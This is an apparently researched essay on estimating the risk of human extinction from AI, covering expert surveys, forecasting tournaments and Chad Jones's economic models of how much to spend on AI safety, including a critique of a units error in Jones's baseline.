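AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied. It asked some of them for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered this version of the question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026). The middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

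Using the mean instead of the median triples the estimate. The mean makes sense if the analyst considers every respondent equally likely to be right, because willingness to pay for a small cut in risk is proportional to the size of the cut. But a minority of very high answers can raise the mean a lot, and has little effect on the median.

AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* introduces the results, and *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, reports the figures. AI Impacts got 2,052 replies to 19,874 invitations, a response rate of 10%, and analysed 1,580 of the replies after removing people it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the same question doubled to 10%, while the mean rose only to 18.3%. People favour round numbers,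 so a modest shift in opinion can move a median from 5% to 10%. Across all versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

This version of the question doesn't specify a time period. If respondents were thinking of the next 75 years, their median answer is equivalent, at a constant rate, to a risk of about 1.4% over ten years. If they were thinking of the next 20 years, the equivalent ten-year risk is about 5%.

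A researcher who gives a high estimate may still worry more about other problems than about extinction. Portfolio mentions a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern.

Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models and got a median of 10%. This is not independent support for the researchers' answer. Kauk thinks the models probably echo what people have written, including published surveys, and warns that their answers may suggest a consensus that people do not share.

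### The forecasting tournament

In 2022 the organisation that became the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which more than 200 people spent four months making forecasts about catastrophes. Some were experts on the dangers, and others were superforecasters, who have unusually good records at predicting events such as elections. The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. The forecasts for AI appear in *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

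| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from AI, domain experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Catastrophe from AI, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe from AI, domain experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The experts' estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100 is about 8 times the superforecasters', and their estimate of the risk by 2030 is about 200 times as high. It is not obvious which group is right. Experts know more about AI, but people who already fear a technology may be more likely to study its dangers. Superforecasters have better forecasting records, but on questions that resolve within months or a few years.

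Both groups expected the risk to rise over time. If the annual risk were constant, the superforecasters' 0.38% by 2100 would imply about 0.04% by 2030, but their actual forecast for 2030 was about 400 times lower. Interpolating between the forecasts for 2030 and 2050 gives a risk for the ten years from 2026 of about 0.01% for the superforecasters and about 0.3% for the experts. These forecasts date from the year ChatGPT appeared, and the forecasters may think differently now.

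The institute's later Longitudinal Expert AI Panel collects forecasts about the progress and use of AI. Portfolio reports that the public expected less progress than the experts did in 71% of the forecasts, and that the median expert expects much less than the heads of the leading AI companies do. These forecasts help estimate when the danger might arrive, but an analyst can't convert them into an extinction risk without a separate judgement about how dangerous advanced AI would be.

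### Statements by people at AI companies

Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade is unusual because it specifies both the event and the period. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* notes that he was giving his personal view, not Anthropic's, and that he called the risk from current models low. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave at least a 10% chance of extinction, which he called "ridiculously high", but it mentions no period. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the odds to a coin toss.

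Nanda and Irving spoke in a series of interviews by Palisade Research, a non-profit. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on the series, says that Palisade admits its sample is unrepresentative. Palisade found people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and members of safety teams are over-represented. One of the interviewees, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, told viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

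The heads of AI companies have also given estimates. Smith (2026), in *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman once put the risk of extinction at about 2%. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has repeatedly said 25%, and once 10%, but his figures cover things going "really, really badly" as well as extinction, so the two men may disagree less than their numbers suggest.

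### Wording, non-response and selection

In 2023, AI Impacts randomly assigned each respondent one of three versions of its question. The median answer was 5% for the general version and 10% for the version about people failing to control advanced AI, although losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction. Random groups of this size should give similar answers, so the wording probably made the difference, perhaps because a named cause makes a disaster easier to imagine. Adding a limit of 100 years to the general version made little difference, with the median still at 5% and the mean at 14.4% instead of 16.2%.

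The team that ran the tournament found the largest effect of wording. They told one group about rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The group's probabilities of extinction were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual form. If the true risk were lower by that factor, a policy that removed the same share of it would be worth about one cent a person instead of $10,000.

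AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its survey methods replies that researchers have seen this effect only once. Someone who believes the probability is 0.0001% but feels obliged to give a whole number would say 0% or 1%, not 5%. People who have thought a lot about the subject also give answers similar to or slightly higher than those of people who haven't, which would be odd if careful thought lowered the number. These are reasonable grounds for keeping the survey answers, though they don't show which form of the question gives better forecasts.

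Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to how AI Impacts framed its question. AI Impacts concedes a related point, that nobody knows how much of the probability in each answer refers to literal extinction. Some respondents wrote that they had other disasters in mind, and AI Impacts thinks the share for extinction may be low. Multiplying the full 10% by a VSL therefore probably overstates the expected deaths.

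Most of the people AI Impacts invited did not respond. A reader commenting on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) suspected that researchers who do not worry about AI were less likely to open the survey. But AI Impacts did not mention risk in its invitation, paid people to take part, and found that 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Respondents who had thought little about the social effects of very advanced AI also gave a median estimate of 5%, so the figure did not come only from people who had thought a lot about the subject.

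The bias could still be substantial. Suppose that researchers who would put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely to answer the 2024 survey as everyone else. They make up 51% of respondents but would then be only about 34% of the researchers invited. There could also be an error in the opposite direction, because staff of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, according to Portfolio. Those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its sample.

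### What the record of forecasts shows

Nobody can score a forecast of extinction, because nobody would be left to score it if extinction happened, and survival wouldn't settle which estimate was right. If people are still alive in 2036, that will fit an estimate of a 0.01% chance of extinction by then, but also an estimate of 10%, which still makes survival 90% likely. People can at least check forecasts of AI progress against what happens.

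AI Impacts asks researchers when machines will have an even chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their answer was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024, so the date moved 19 years earlier in eight years. They give much later dates when asked about automating every occupation, 2098 in the latest survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an even wider gap in the 2023 survey, between 2047 and 2116.

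Researchers keep revising their forecasts in the same direction, but the latest date may still be wrong, and the revisions are weak evidence about whether advanced AI would be dangerous. From 2016 to 2023, the median risk on AI Impacts' main questions stayed at about 5% while the expected date moved 14 years closer. If the danger comes when such machines arrive, the same total risk now comes sooner, and converting it to a constant rate is more likely to understate the risk over the next ten years.

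### Whether the probabilities are good enough for policy

Regulators usually estimate a probability from past events or a tested model. For extinction by AI they have neither, only people's judgements, which differ by factors of hundreds. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, said in September 2026 that a 10% chance within a decade did not seem unreasonable. But he also said "Nobody knows how to estimate it", as International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports. The same uncertainty is behind Chevalier's question about how the public could judge safety spending.

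A good theory could make up for missing data, but economists dispute the theory as well. Joshua Gans responds to the argument that a superintelligent AI would kill people because it saw them as a threat to its existence. He argues that people value AI too much to slow it down, so they would have no reason to threaten it. The AI would then have no reason to kill them, at least while it remained useful to them. This argument lowers only the risk that an AI would kill in self-defense. An AI might still harm people in pursuit of some other goal, and people might use AI to kill, a danger that Gans takes seriously.

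AI Impacts answers the general objection by pointing out that a government that lets a technology go ahead is guessing about its future harms just as much as one that restricts it. Suppose a policy would cost $1,000 a person and remove a tenth of the extinction risk over ten years. Its break-even risk reduction is 0.01 percentage points, so officials who reject it on cost-benefit grounds are acting as if the whole risk were below 0.1%, even if they decline to give an estimate. They may have good reasons for believing the risk is that low.

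The inference works only if officials accept that the policy would remove a tenth of the risk. They might think the risk is 5% but that the policy wouldn't reduce it. Needing an estimate also doesn't make any particular estimate reliable. AI Impacts describes its own results as rough and would often rather people use them as a reason for closer analysis than act on the exact figures. An analyst can follow that advice by trying several estimates to see whether the decision changes.

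### From tournament forecasts to dollars

The forum post applies Shulman and Thornley's method to the superforecasters' figures. Their 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 amounts to about 1.5 million expected deaths in the United States, given the population projected for that year. The post then values a 1% cut in this risk, meaning 1% of the 0.38% and not one percentage point. That saves 15,000 expected lives. With a VSL of $7 million and a discount rate of 3% over the 78 years from 2022, the cut is worth

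15,000 × $7 million ÷ 1.03⁷⁸ ≈ $10.5 billion

The arithmetic is correct. The result is much smaller than the $3.4 trillion in the running example mainly because the risk falls by only 0.0038 percentage points, about a twenty-sixth as much as in that example, and because discounting divides the value by ten. The two calculations also count different people, since most people who will be alive in 2100 have not yet been born.

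For extinction from all causes, the post values a 1% cut in the risk up to 2050 at $34.5 billion, but a 1% cut in the risk up to 2100 at $27.5 billion. The longer period contains the shorter one, so the cut up to 2100 can't be worth less. This happens because the post dates every death to the last year of the period, a simplification its author acknowledges. Dating the deaths expected before 2050 to that year, and the rest to 2100, raises the value of the cut up to 2100 to about $54 billion for all causes, and from $10.5 billion to about $13 billion for AI.

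The choice of forecaster makes a bigger difference. With the domain experts' estimate of a 3% risk by 2100, the post's formula gives about $83 billion. For the period up to 2050, it gives $3.4 billion with the superforecasters' risk estimate and about $125 billion with the experts'.

The post cites Toby Ord's estimate that the world spent $10 million to $50 million on reducing AI risk in 2020. That is far less than $10.5 billion, but nobody knows how much this spending lowered the risk. The post therefore recommends spending more only if there are measures that reduce the risk enough to justify their cost.

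### The policy needs Δ, not δ

All these surveys and forecasts estimate δ, but a policy's value depends on Δ, the amount by which it lowers δ. A 10% risk justifies no spending if nobody can lower it. A policy that cuts a risk from 0.3% to 0.2% is worth as much as the one in the running example.

An estimate of δ is still useful, because Δ cannot be larger than δ. The table converts the main estimates to ten-year risks, assuming a constant rate, and shows how much of each risk a policy would have to remove to achieve the 0.1-point cut in the running example.

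| Estimate | Risk over ten years | Share that a 0.1-point cut removes |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, more than 10% within a decade | More than 10% | Less than 1% |
| AI Impacts 2024 survey, median of 10%, assuming 75 years | 1.4% | 7% |
| AI Impacts 2023 survey, median of 5% within 100 years | 0.5% | 20% |
| Tournament experts, 3% by 2100 | 0.4% | 26% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 0.38% by 2100 | 0.05% | More than all of it |

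The two AI Impacts rows include disempowerment, so the figures for extinction alone would be lower. The superforecasters' estimate of the total risk is below 0.1 points, so a 0.1-point cut is impossible, and removing the entire risk would be worth about $5,000 a person. The 1% in the running example is near the middle of the table. It is reasonable for illustration, but it doesn't come from a survey or tournament.

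A high δ doesn't imply a high Δ. According to the Financial Express, Hubinger also said that researchers do not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, or making it act as people intend. That could mean that money spent on research now would achieve a great deal or very little.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closer to estimating Δ. It reports the judgements of 272 experts on 24 risks from AI between 2025 and 2030. The experts gave 18 of those risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if business continues as usual, but only five if pragmatic safety measures are in place. Those five include dangerous capabilities, as well as weapons and cyberattacks. The experts evidently think that safety measures can work. But a catastrophe here can mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is far short of extinction. The counts also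 don't show how far each risk fell, since a drop from 11% to 9% counts the same as a drop from 60% to 1%.

Researchers could estimate Δ more directly by asking forecasters for the chance that AI kills everyone by 2036 if the government adopts a particular safety programme, and the chance if it does not. The answers would still be judgements, but the difference between them is the number required for a cost-benefit analysis.

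## How much to spend when safety measures work imperfectly

A government can fund research, testing and inspections to reduce extinction risk, but these may not reduce it by much. Jones's 2025 paper on safety spending models how much the risk falls for a given amount of spending, so it can estimate optimal spending as well as willingness to pay.

### The choice between consumption and safety

Jones divides the future into a first period of T years, ten in the baseline, and everything after it. People have an income y in the first period. They spend x of it on safety and consume the rest. At the end of the period, AI kills everyone with probability δ(x), which falls as x rises. People choose x to maximise

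u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x))·βV

where V is the utility of the life they would have left after the first period, and β discounts it because it comes later. People live through the first period whatever happens, so they give up some consumption for certain in return for a better chance of the years that follow.

At the best level of spending, the last dollar costs people as much utility as it gains them:

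u′(c) = −δ′(x)·βV

The left side is the utility of one more dollar of consumption. On the right, −δ′(x) is the fall in risk when everyone pays one more dollar.

The same condition is easier to use in the form given by Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*. Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, rearranges it to

−δ′(x) = 1/VSL

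With a VSL of $10 million, a country should keep spending as long as one more dollar per person lowers the risk by at least 1 in 10 million. In the United States, that means each additional $340 million has to lower the risk by at least 0.00001 percentage points.

### How spending lowers the risk

To apply this rule, Jones needs an equation for the effect of spending. He assumes

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀·e^(−ax)

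where δ₀ is the risk with no safety spending. The first term is the part of the risk that no amount of money can remove. The second is the removable part, which shrinks by the same fraction with every equal outlay. The constant a sets how fast it shrinks, and Jones derives it from ξ, the share of the removable risk that a full year's GDP would eliminate.

In the baseline, δ₀ is 1% and φ and ξ are both 0.5, so each year's worth of GDP spent on safety halves the remaining removable risk. The first lowers the extinction risk from 1% to 0.75%, the second to 0.625%, and the third to about 0.56%. Further spending can't lower the risk below 0.5%.

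### A first estimate from three factors

Before solving the model, Jones rearranges the condition for optimal spending into a product of three factors. If s is the share of income that goes to safety, then

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × βV/(u′(c)c)

The first factor, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The others are the risk itself and the value of people's remaining lives, measured in years of consumption. Jones uses 0.01, 1% and 180, which he regards as low values, and gets 1.8% of GDP. With an η of 0.01, doubling safety spending would lower a 1% risk only to 0.993%.

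However, the inputs are uncertain. In slides from July 2025, Jones reached the same 1.8% with an η of 0.1 and a risk of 0.1%. Using the lower value of each input from the two versions gives 0.18%, and using the higher values gives about 18%. Lashkari put two question marks beside the 0.01.

The 1.8% is also a share of one year's consumption, paid once. In dollars, it is 0.01 × 1% × $10 million, or $1,000 a person for the whole ten years. That is $100 a person each year, or $34 billion a year for the country, about 0.12% of GDP.

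A fixed η also implies that it is always worth spending something. If η is always 0.01, going from $1 million to $2 million lowers the risk by the same proportion as going from $1 billion to $2 billion, so the first few dollars are always well worth spending. Jones's equation for δ(x) limits how much the first dollar can reduce the risk, and if that reduction is worth less than a dollar, optimal spending is zero. Nobody has data showing which curve is closer to the truth.

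### Solving the baseline

Jones chooses units in which income, y, equals 1, and treats consumption and GDP as the same. He sets the curvature of utility, γ (θ in the paper), at 2, so a dollar is worth 1/(1 − s)² times as much after people give up a share s of their income.

He starts with a life worth 180 years of consumption. Ten years of ageing and discounting reduce that to about 122, and the condition for optimal spending becomes

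1/(1 − s)² = 6.93 × 0.5 × 0.01 × 122 × e^(−6.93s)

or, after rearranging,

e^(6.93s) = 4.23(1 − s)²

The 6.93 is ten times 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, because each of the ten years' GDP could halve the removable risk.

The left side rises with s and the right side falls, so there is one solution, and trial and error finds it quickly. At s = 10%, the left side is 2.0 and the right side 3.4, so more spending is worthwhile. At 20%, they are 4.0 and 2.7, which is too much spending. They meet at 15.8%, where both are about 3.0. The risk that remains is

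0.5% + 0.5% × e^(−6.93 × 0.158) ≈ 0.67%

At this solution, the three factors in the earlier formula are 0.275, 0.67% and about 103, rather than 0.01, 1% and 180. Most of the difference between 1.8% and 15.8% comes from the first factor, η, which is more than 27 times Jones's first guess.

The paper also offers a shortcut:

s ≈ WTP − 1/(ξT)

Eliminating all of the removable risk is worth 0.5% of roughly 120 years of consumption, or 0.6 of a year's consumption. Subtracting 1/(0.5 × 10), or 0.2, gives 40% of GDP. Jones points out that this result is too large for the approximations behind it to hold. The largest error comes from replacing the curve e^(6.93s) with a straight line, which greatly understates how quickly returns to spending diminish. Using the true curve lowers the answer to about 21%. The shortcut also ignores that consumption becomes more valuable as people give it up, and allowing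 for that as well lowers the answer to 15.8%.

### Counting all ten years of cost

The algebra is right, but the paper's units don't match here. The 6.93 is correct only if s is a share of ten years' GDP, since it is based on the country being able to spend that much. The 122 is in single years of consumption, so it should be 12.2 when measured in ten-year blocks like the spending.

With that change, the condition becomes

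e^(6.93s) = 0.423(1 − s)²

At zero spending, the left side is 1 and the right side is 0.423, and the gap widens as s rises. The first dollar buys 42 cents' worth of safety, so optimal spending in the baseline is zero.

The result is still wrong if s is read as a share of a single year's GDP. The 122 would then be right, but spending 15.8% of one year's GDP would remove only about 10% of the removable risk, compared with the two-thirds that the paper reports.

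The abstract of the book chapter version of the paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), still claims that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases considered. Jones used the same equations and baseline in slides from August 2025.

### How cheap safety would have to be

A baseline of zero means only that halving the removable risk is not worth a full year's GDP, or $29 trillion, not that all safety spending is a waste. The evidence gives no reason to assume that price rather than $3 trillion or $10 billion.

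In the running example, if safety measures can remove half of a 1% risk, removing that half is worth $17 trillion to Americans. The table shows how much they should spend in total, depending on how much it costs to halve the removable part. The table leaves out discounting, ageing and the growing scarcity of consumption, which would all lower the amounts somewhat.

| Cost of halving the removable risk | Value of safety bought by the first dollar | Optimal spending over ten years | Share of GDP a year | Extinction risk left |
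|---|---|---|---|---|
| $29 trillion (Jones's baseline) | $0.40 | $0 | 0% | 1% |
| $10 trillion | $1.18 | $2.4 trillion | 0.8% | 0.92% |
| $3 trillion | $3.90 | $5.9 trillion | 2.0% | 0.63% |
| $1 trillion | $12 | $3.6 trillion | 1.2% | 0.54% |
| $100 billion | $118 | $690 billion | 0.2% | 0.50% |
| $10 billion | $1,180 | $100 billion | 0.03% | 0.50% |

Spending is worthwhile only if halving the removable risk costs less than about $12 trillion. Below that threshold, optimal spending rises as safety gets cheaper, but only up to a point, because once safety is cheap enough, a modest budget removes nearly all the removable risk. With these inputs, optimal spending never exceeds about $6.3 trillion, or 2.1% of GDP a year, however effective it is.

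Jones's range for ξ excludes the possibility that a few hundred billion dollars of good research could halve the removable risk. Even at 0.99, the highest value he considers, halving it costs $4.4 trillion. The mismatch of units partly hides this, because it makes every dollar look ten times as effective.

### What the money would buy

Jones does not claim to have measured ξ. His July 2025 slides list the evidence on the effectiveness of safety spending among the open questions. A drug company can test a vaccine, and NASA could measure how far its spacecraft moved an asteroid. But survival would not show that an AI safety programme had worked, because everyone would most likely survive even if the programme were useless.

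Chevalier considers the technology for stopping asteroids far better and far more clearly defined than anything available for AI. She thinks a space agency with several years' warning may eventually be almost certain to deflect an asteroid. Lashkari similarly contrasts AI with Covid-19, where the deaths and the costs of responding were fairly clear. He also compares AI with climate change, on which he says the United States spends 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP. That shows a rich country can spend on this scale, but much of the money can go on things with known prices and effects, such as wind turbines.

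With US GDP at $29 trillion, the paper's 15.8% comes to about $4.6 trillion a year. Lashkari, commenting on the paper, put all investment in AI at about 1% of US GDP, so the safety budget would be about 16 times as large. If a safety researcher costs $1 million a year, including computers, $4.6 trillion would pay for 4.6 million researchers, and $100 billion would pay for 100,000. AI Impacts found about 20,000 people who had recently published at the leading AI venues.

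A safety budget can grow much faster than the number of qualified researchers. If the supply of researchers is fixed in the short run, extra money mostly raises their pay. This transfers money from taxpayers to researchers without a loss to the country as a whole, so the programme costs the country less than its budget, but it also produces less safety than the budget suggests. Computing power may be as scarce as researchers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* treats the problem as one of dividing the most advanced computing power between making AI more capable and making it safer.

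In Jones's model, the timing of spending within the ten years doesn't matter, because its effect depends only on the total and the danger comes at the end. Other assumptions favour spending early. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) treats safety knowledge as a stock that reduces the hazard once researchers have built it up. Suppose the 1% risk is spread evenly over the ten years, and a discovery removes a tenth of it from then on. The discovery lowers the total risk by 0.09 percentage points if it is made at the end of the first year, but by only 0.01 if it is made at the end of the ninth. Research may also take years to change how companies build AI, in which case money spent near the end would come too late to reduce the risk.

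On the other hand, researchers who wait can study the dangerous systems themselves and may have better AI tools to help them. The spending would also be less painful once AI has made the country richer, but Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, warns that the harms could come first. He expects AI's economic benefits to arrive slowly because the tasks that machines still do badly hold back the rest of the economy, but someone could use AI to do harm before machines improve at those tasks.

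Early spending also helps a government learn whether spending more is worthwhile. Suppose there is an even chance that $1 trillion would halve the removable risk, and an even chance that no amount would reduce it. A government that had to set its whole budget in advance should spend about $2.6 trillion, for an expected gain of $4.5 trillion after costs. If $100 billion of early work revealed which case was true, the government could stop there or raise its total spending to $3.6 trillion, and the expected gain would be about $6 trillion. Real research is unlikely to give such a clear answer, but the example shows why a single fixed budget for ten years is a poor plan. Lashkari suggests a model in which society adjusts its use of AI and its safety spending each period as it learns more.

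He also raises ambiguity aversion, which here means choosing whatever does best under the worst plausible probabilities. This is a reason to spend more if people are unsure only about δ₀. If they are also unsure whether safety measures work at all, the worst case is a high risk that money cannot reduce, so the best choice under this rule is to spend nothing.

The calculation leaves out the benefit of reducing the risk of catastrophes that would not kill anyone. Lashkari's examples include mass unemployment and a concentration of political power. Safety work that also made these less likely would be worth more than the lives it saved.

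### Current spending and claims of underinvestment

Several economists think the world spends far too little on AI safety. Jones told Gilson that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". Growiec and Prettner, introducing their paper on a forum, wrote that the world spends "close to zero dollars" on the risk. Chevalier doubts the public would pay as much as Jones's figures imply, but she thinks it incontrovertible that society should invest significantly more, given what experts forecast. She adds that Congress and the president, in their 2026 budgets, kept up spending on asteroid defence but cut it on AI risk.

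Figures for current spending are much weaker than these claims. In July 2025, Jones listed the amount as another of his open questions. Toby Ord estimated that worldwide spending in 2020 was $10 million to $50 million. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) gives just over $100 million for 2024. ("OOMs" are factors of ten.) The post cites no source for this figure and does not explain what it includes, and its author says AI helped to write it.

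Total safety spending would be small if it included only grants to independent researchers, and much larger if it included everything AI companies do to make their products behave as intended. Training a model to follow instructions, for example, makes it both safer and easier to sell. Lashkari doubts that analysts can separate safety spending from AI development at all, since most proposals for reducing the risk also affect how companies build AI.

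Impatient_Longtermist concludes that the United States alone should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times as much on reducing AI risk as the world did in 2024. The range comes from Jones's results, which the post gives as 1% to 8% of GDP, or $290 billion to $1.5 trillion a year, although 8% of GDP is about $2.3 trillion. The multiples also depend on an unsourced figure for current spending, and Jones's results count ten years of costs as one year's.

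A weaker claim of underinvestment holds despite both problems. In the calculation behind the table, $100 million a year would be enough only if halving the removable risk cost less than about $60 million, or roughly $12 trillion or more. At any cost in between, the country should spend more. If current spending were $1 billion a year instead, the lower limit would rise to about $710 million. This argument depends on the extinction risk being about 1% and half of it being removable, and anyone who thinks that money can't reduce the risk will reject it.

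A simpler test is how much a programme must lower the extinction risk to break even. A programme of $1 billion a year for ten years costs about $29 a person, so it breaks even if it lowers the risk by 1 in 340,000. Jones has said since August 2025 that it is easy to justify spending a third of 1% of GDP, or about $100 billion. If that is a yearly amount for ten years, the programme has to lower the risk by about 0.03 percentage points, or 3% of a 1% risk. The spending would not achieve that in Jones's baseline, but the reduction is much smaller than the one needed to justify spending 15.8% of GDP.

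Readers sometimes mistake willingness to pay (WTP) for a recommended budget. In *I think we will be ok*, Gans takes Jones's argument to mean that society should probably spend 5% of GDP on the risk. That figure spreads $100,000 per person, the value of removing a 1% risk entirely, over twenty years. In his 2026 slides, Jones calls this reasoning incomplete because it ignores how well the spending works.

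A reader called Midtermist12 raised a different objection in a comment on the forum post. Charities recommended by GiveWell, which looks for the most cost-effective ones, save a life in a poor country for about $5,000. Jones's calculation uses $10 million, which is 2,000 times as much, but that is the most Americans would pay to prevent a death rather than the cost of preventing one. A 0.1-percentage-point cut in extinction risk prevents about 8.2 million expected deaths worldwide, so it would match the charities' cost per life if it cost about $41 billion. If it cost $3.4 trillion, the charities would save more than 80 times as many lives for the same money. The post's author replied that Jones was addressing policymakers, who ordinarily count only their own citizens.

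There is also reason to expect too little spending, whatever the current figure is, because an AI company bears the whole cost of its safety work while everyone shares the benefit. Jones described the result to Gilson as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company reasons that slowing down on its own would achieve little. Jones suggests a tax on GPUs, but it might only partly correct this. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* cites work from 2023 showing that taxes fall short when developers disagree about the risk, because the least worried developer is the one that most needs restraining.

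### Safety work without delay

In Jones's model, spending on safety does not change when AI arrives or how much it raises output. The model therefore estimates how much is worth spending to make AI safer, but not how much is worth giving up to delay it.

Gans thinks this leaves out the one known way to deal with the risk from superintelligent AI, which is to slow AI's improvement dramatically. He doesn't expect that to happen because AI is too valuable. If he is right that only slowing down would work, ξ is close to zero for research alone, and a larger research budget would achieve very little. Jones's August 2025 slides do list slowing down as a possible strategy, along with concentrating on narrow uses of AI such as medical research.

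Many safety measures combine direct spending with slower AI development. If companies must test a system for six months before releasing it, they spend money on staff and computers, and the economy loses the output the system would have produced in that time. A tax on GPUs raises money for research and makes AI development more expensive. Jones's x includes only the direct spending, so an analyst has to add the cost of any delay separately.

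## How much risk faster growth and longer lives can justify

The model of safety spending takes AI's arrival and its benefits as given. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones asks how large a risk of extinction those benefits are worth. In the first of the paper's two models, each year of using AI adds to the risk, and in the second, people take the whole risk at once.

### When to stop using a risky AI

In the first model, AI raises consumption at a rate g for as long as people use it, and δ is the risk of extinction from each year of use. After T years, people have survived with probability e^(−δT), and survivors consume c₀e^(gT) in every later year. They choose T to maximise

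e^(−δT) · u(c₀e^(gT))

The size of the population and the discount rate multiply the value of every choice equally, so they don't affect the answer.

One more year of use raises consumption by g·c, which is worth g·c·u′(c) in utility. It also brings a probability δ of losing u(c). Dividing both by u′(c)·c shows that people should keep using the AI as long as δ·v(c) is less than g, and stop when

v(c) = g/δ

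A year of life is now worth about 6 times a year's consumption. If AI brings 10% growth at a risk of 1% a year, the risk in the first year of use is equivalent to losing 1% × 6, or 6% of consumption, while growth adds 10%. This ratio of the value of a year of life to a year's consumption, v(c), rises as people get richer, and they should stop using AI when it reaches 10, because the risk then offsets the growth. Set today's consumption to 1. If γ = 1, v(c) is 6 + log c, so log c has to reach 4, which means consumption about 55 times today's. If γ = 2, v(c) is 7c − 1, so c has to reach only 11/7, or about 1.6 times today's.

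| γ | Rise in consumption before stopping | Years of use | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55-fold | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 57% | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.4 | 2% |

American output per person has risen about 18-fold since 1870. A 55-fold rise is roughly the growth of the past 2,000 years, according to *Chad Jones on The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Princeton BCF's summary of a lecture.

At a risk of 2% a year, the danger in the first year of use is equivalent to losing 12% of consumption, but the gain is only 10%, so people should not use the AI at all, whatever γ is. Using it is worthwhile only if the risk is below 10% ÷ 6, or about 1.7% a year. Jones calls the 1% and 2% "completely made up". The threshold also depends on the value of life, and rises to 2.2% with the multiple of about 4.5 that his 2025 paper implies. At a risk of 2% a year, people should then use the AI for five years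 if γ = 1, and for nearly a year if γ = 2.

The one-in-three gamble is also only slightly better than stopping earlier. With γ = 1, using AI for 40 years raises expected utility per year of life from 6 to 6.70, with a 33% risk of extinction. Stopping after 20 years raises it to 6.55, with an 18% risk. The second 20 years therefore add 15 percentage points of risk for about a fifth of the total gain.

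### A risk taken once

In the second model, the whole risk comes at the moment people start using the AI. Consumption then grows at 10% a year instead of 2%. Everyone has a 1% chance of dying each year from ordinary causes, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. Jones discounts the future at 1% a year after allowing for births, and the chance of dying adds another 1%, so the total discount rate is 2%.

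With γ = 2, utility is 7 − 1/c. Adding up all future years gives

without AI: 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 325

with AI: 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.10) ≈ 341.7

The AI is worth using if (1 − δ) × 341.7 is more than 325, so the maximum acceptable risk δ* is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%. The table shows the results for other cases, including one in which AI immediately makes consumption unlimited.

| γ | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption | 10% growth, mortality halved | Unlimited consumption, mortality halved |
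|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

At γ = 1.5, a value between those Jones reports, the same formula gives 10% for growth alone and 34% if mortality also halves.

Unlimited consumption adds little when γ = 2 because people already have 6 of the 7 units of utility that any amount of consumption could give them. Ordinary growth of 2% a year would eventually provide the remaining seventh without AI, and after discounting it captures half the benefit. That leaves half of a seventh, or 7.1%. Growth of 10% a year is enough to get more than two-thirds of the way to that figure.

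When γ is 1 or less, utility has no upper limit, so people should accept any risk short of certain death in exchange for unlimited consumption. Jones finds this unappealing, and economists mostly use values of γ above 1.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the risk of extinction a person would accept in exchange for AI's benefits. A LessWrong post, *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x risk vs growth*, compares the results in Jones's paper with a value of 2% and notes that some are much higher. If AI does not lengthen lives, the result for γ = 3 is close to 2%.

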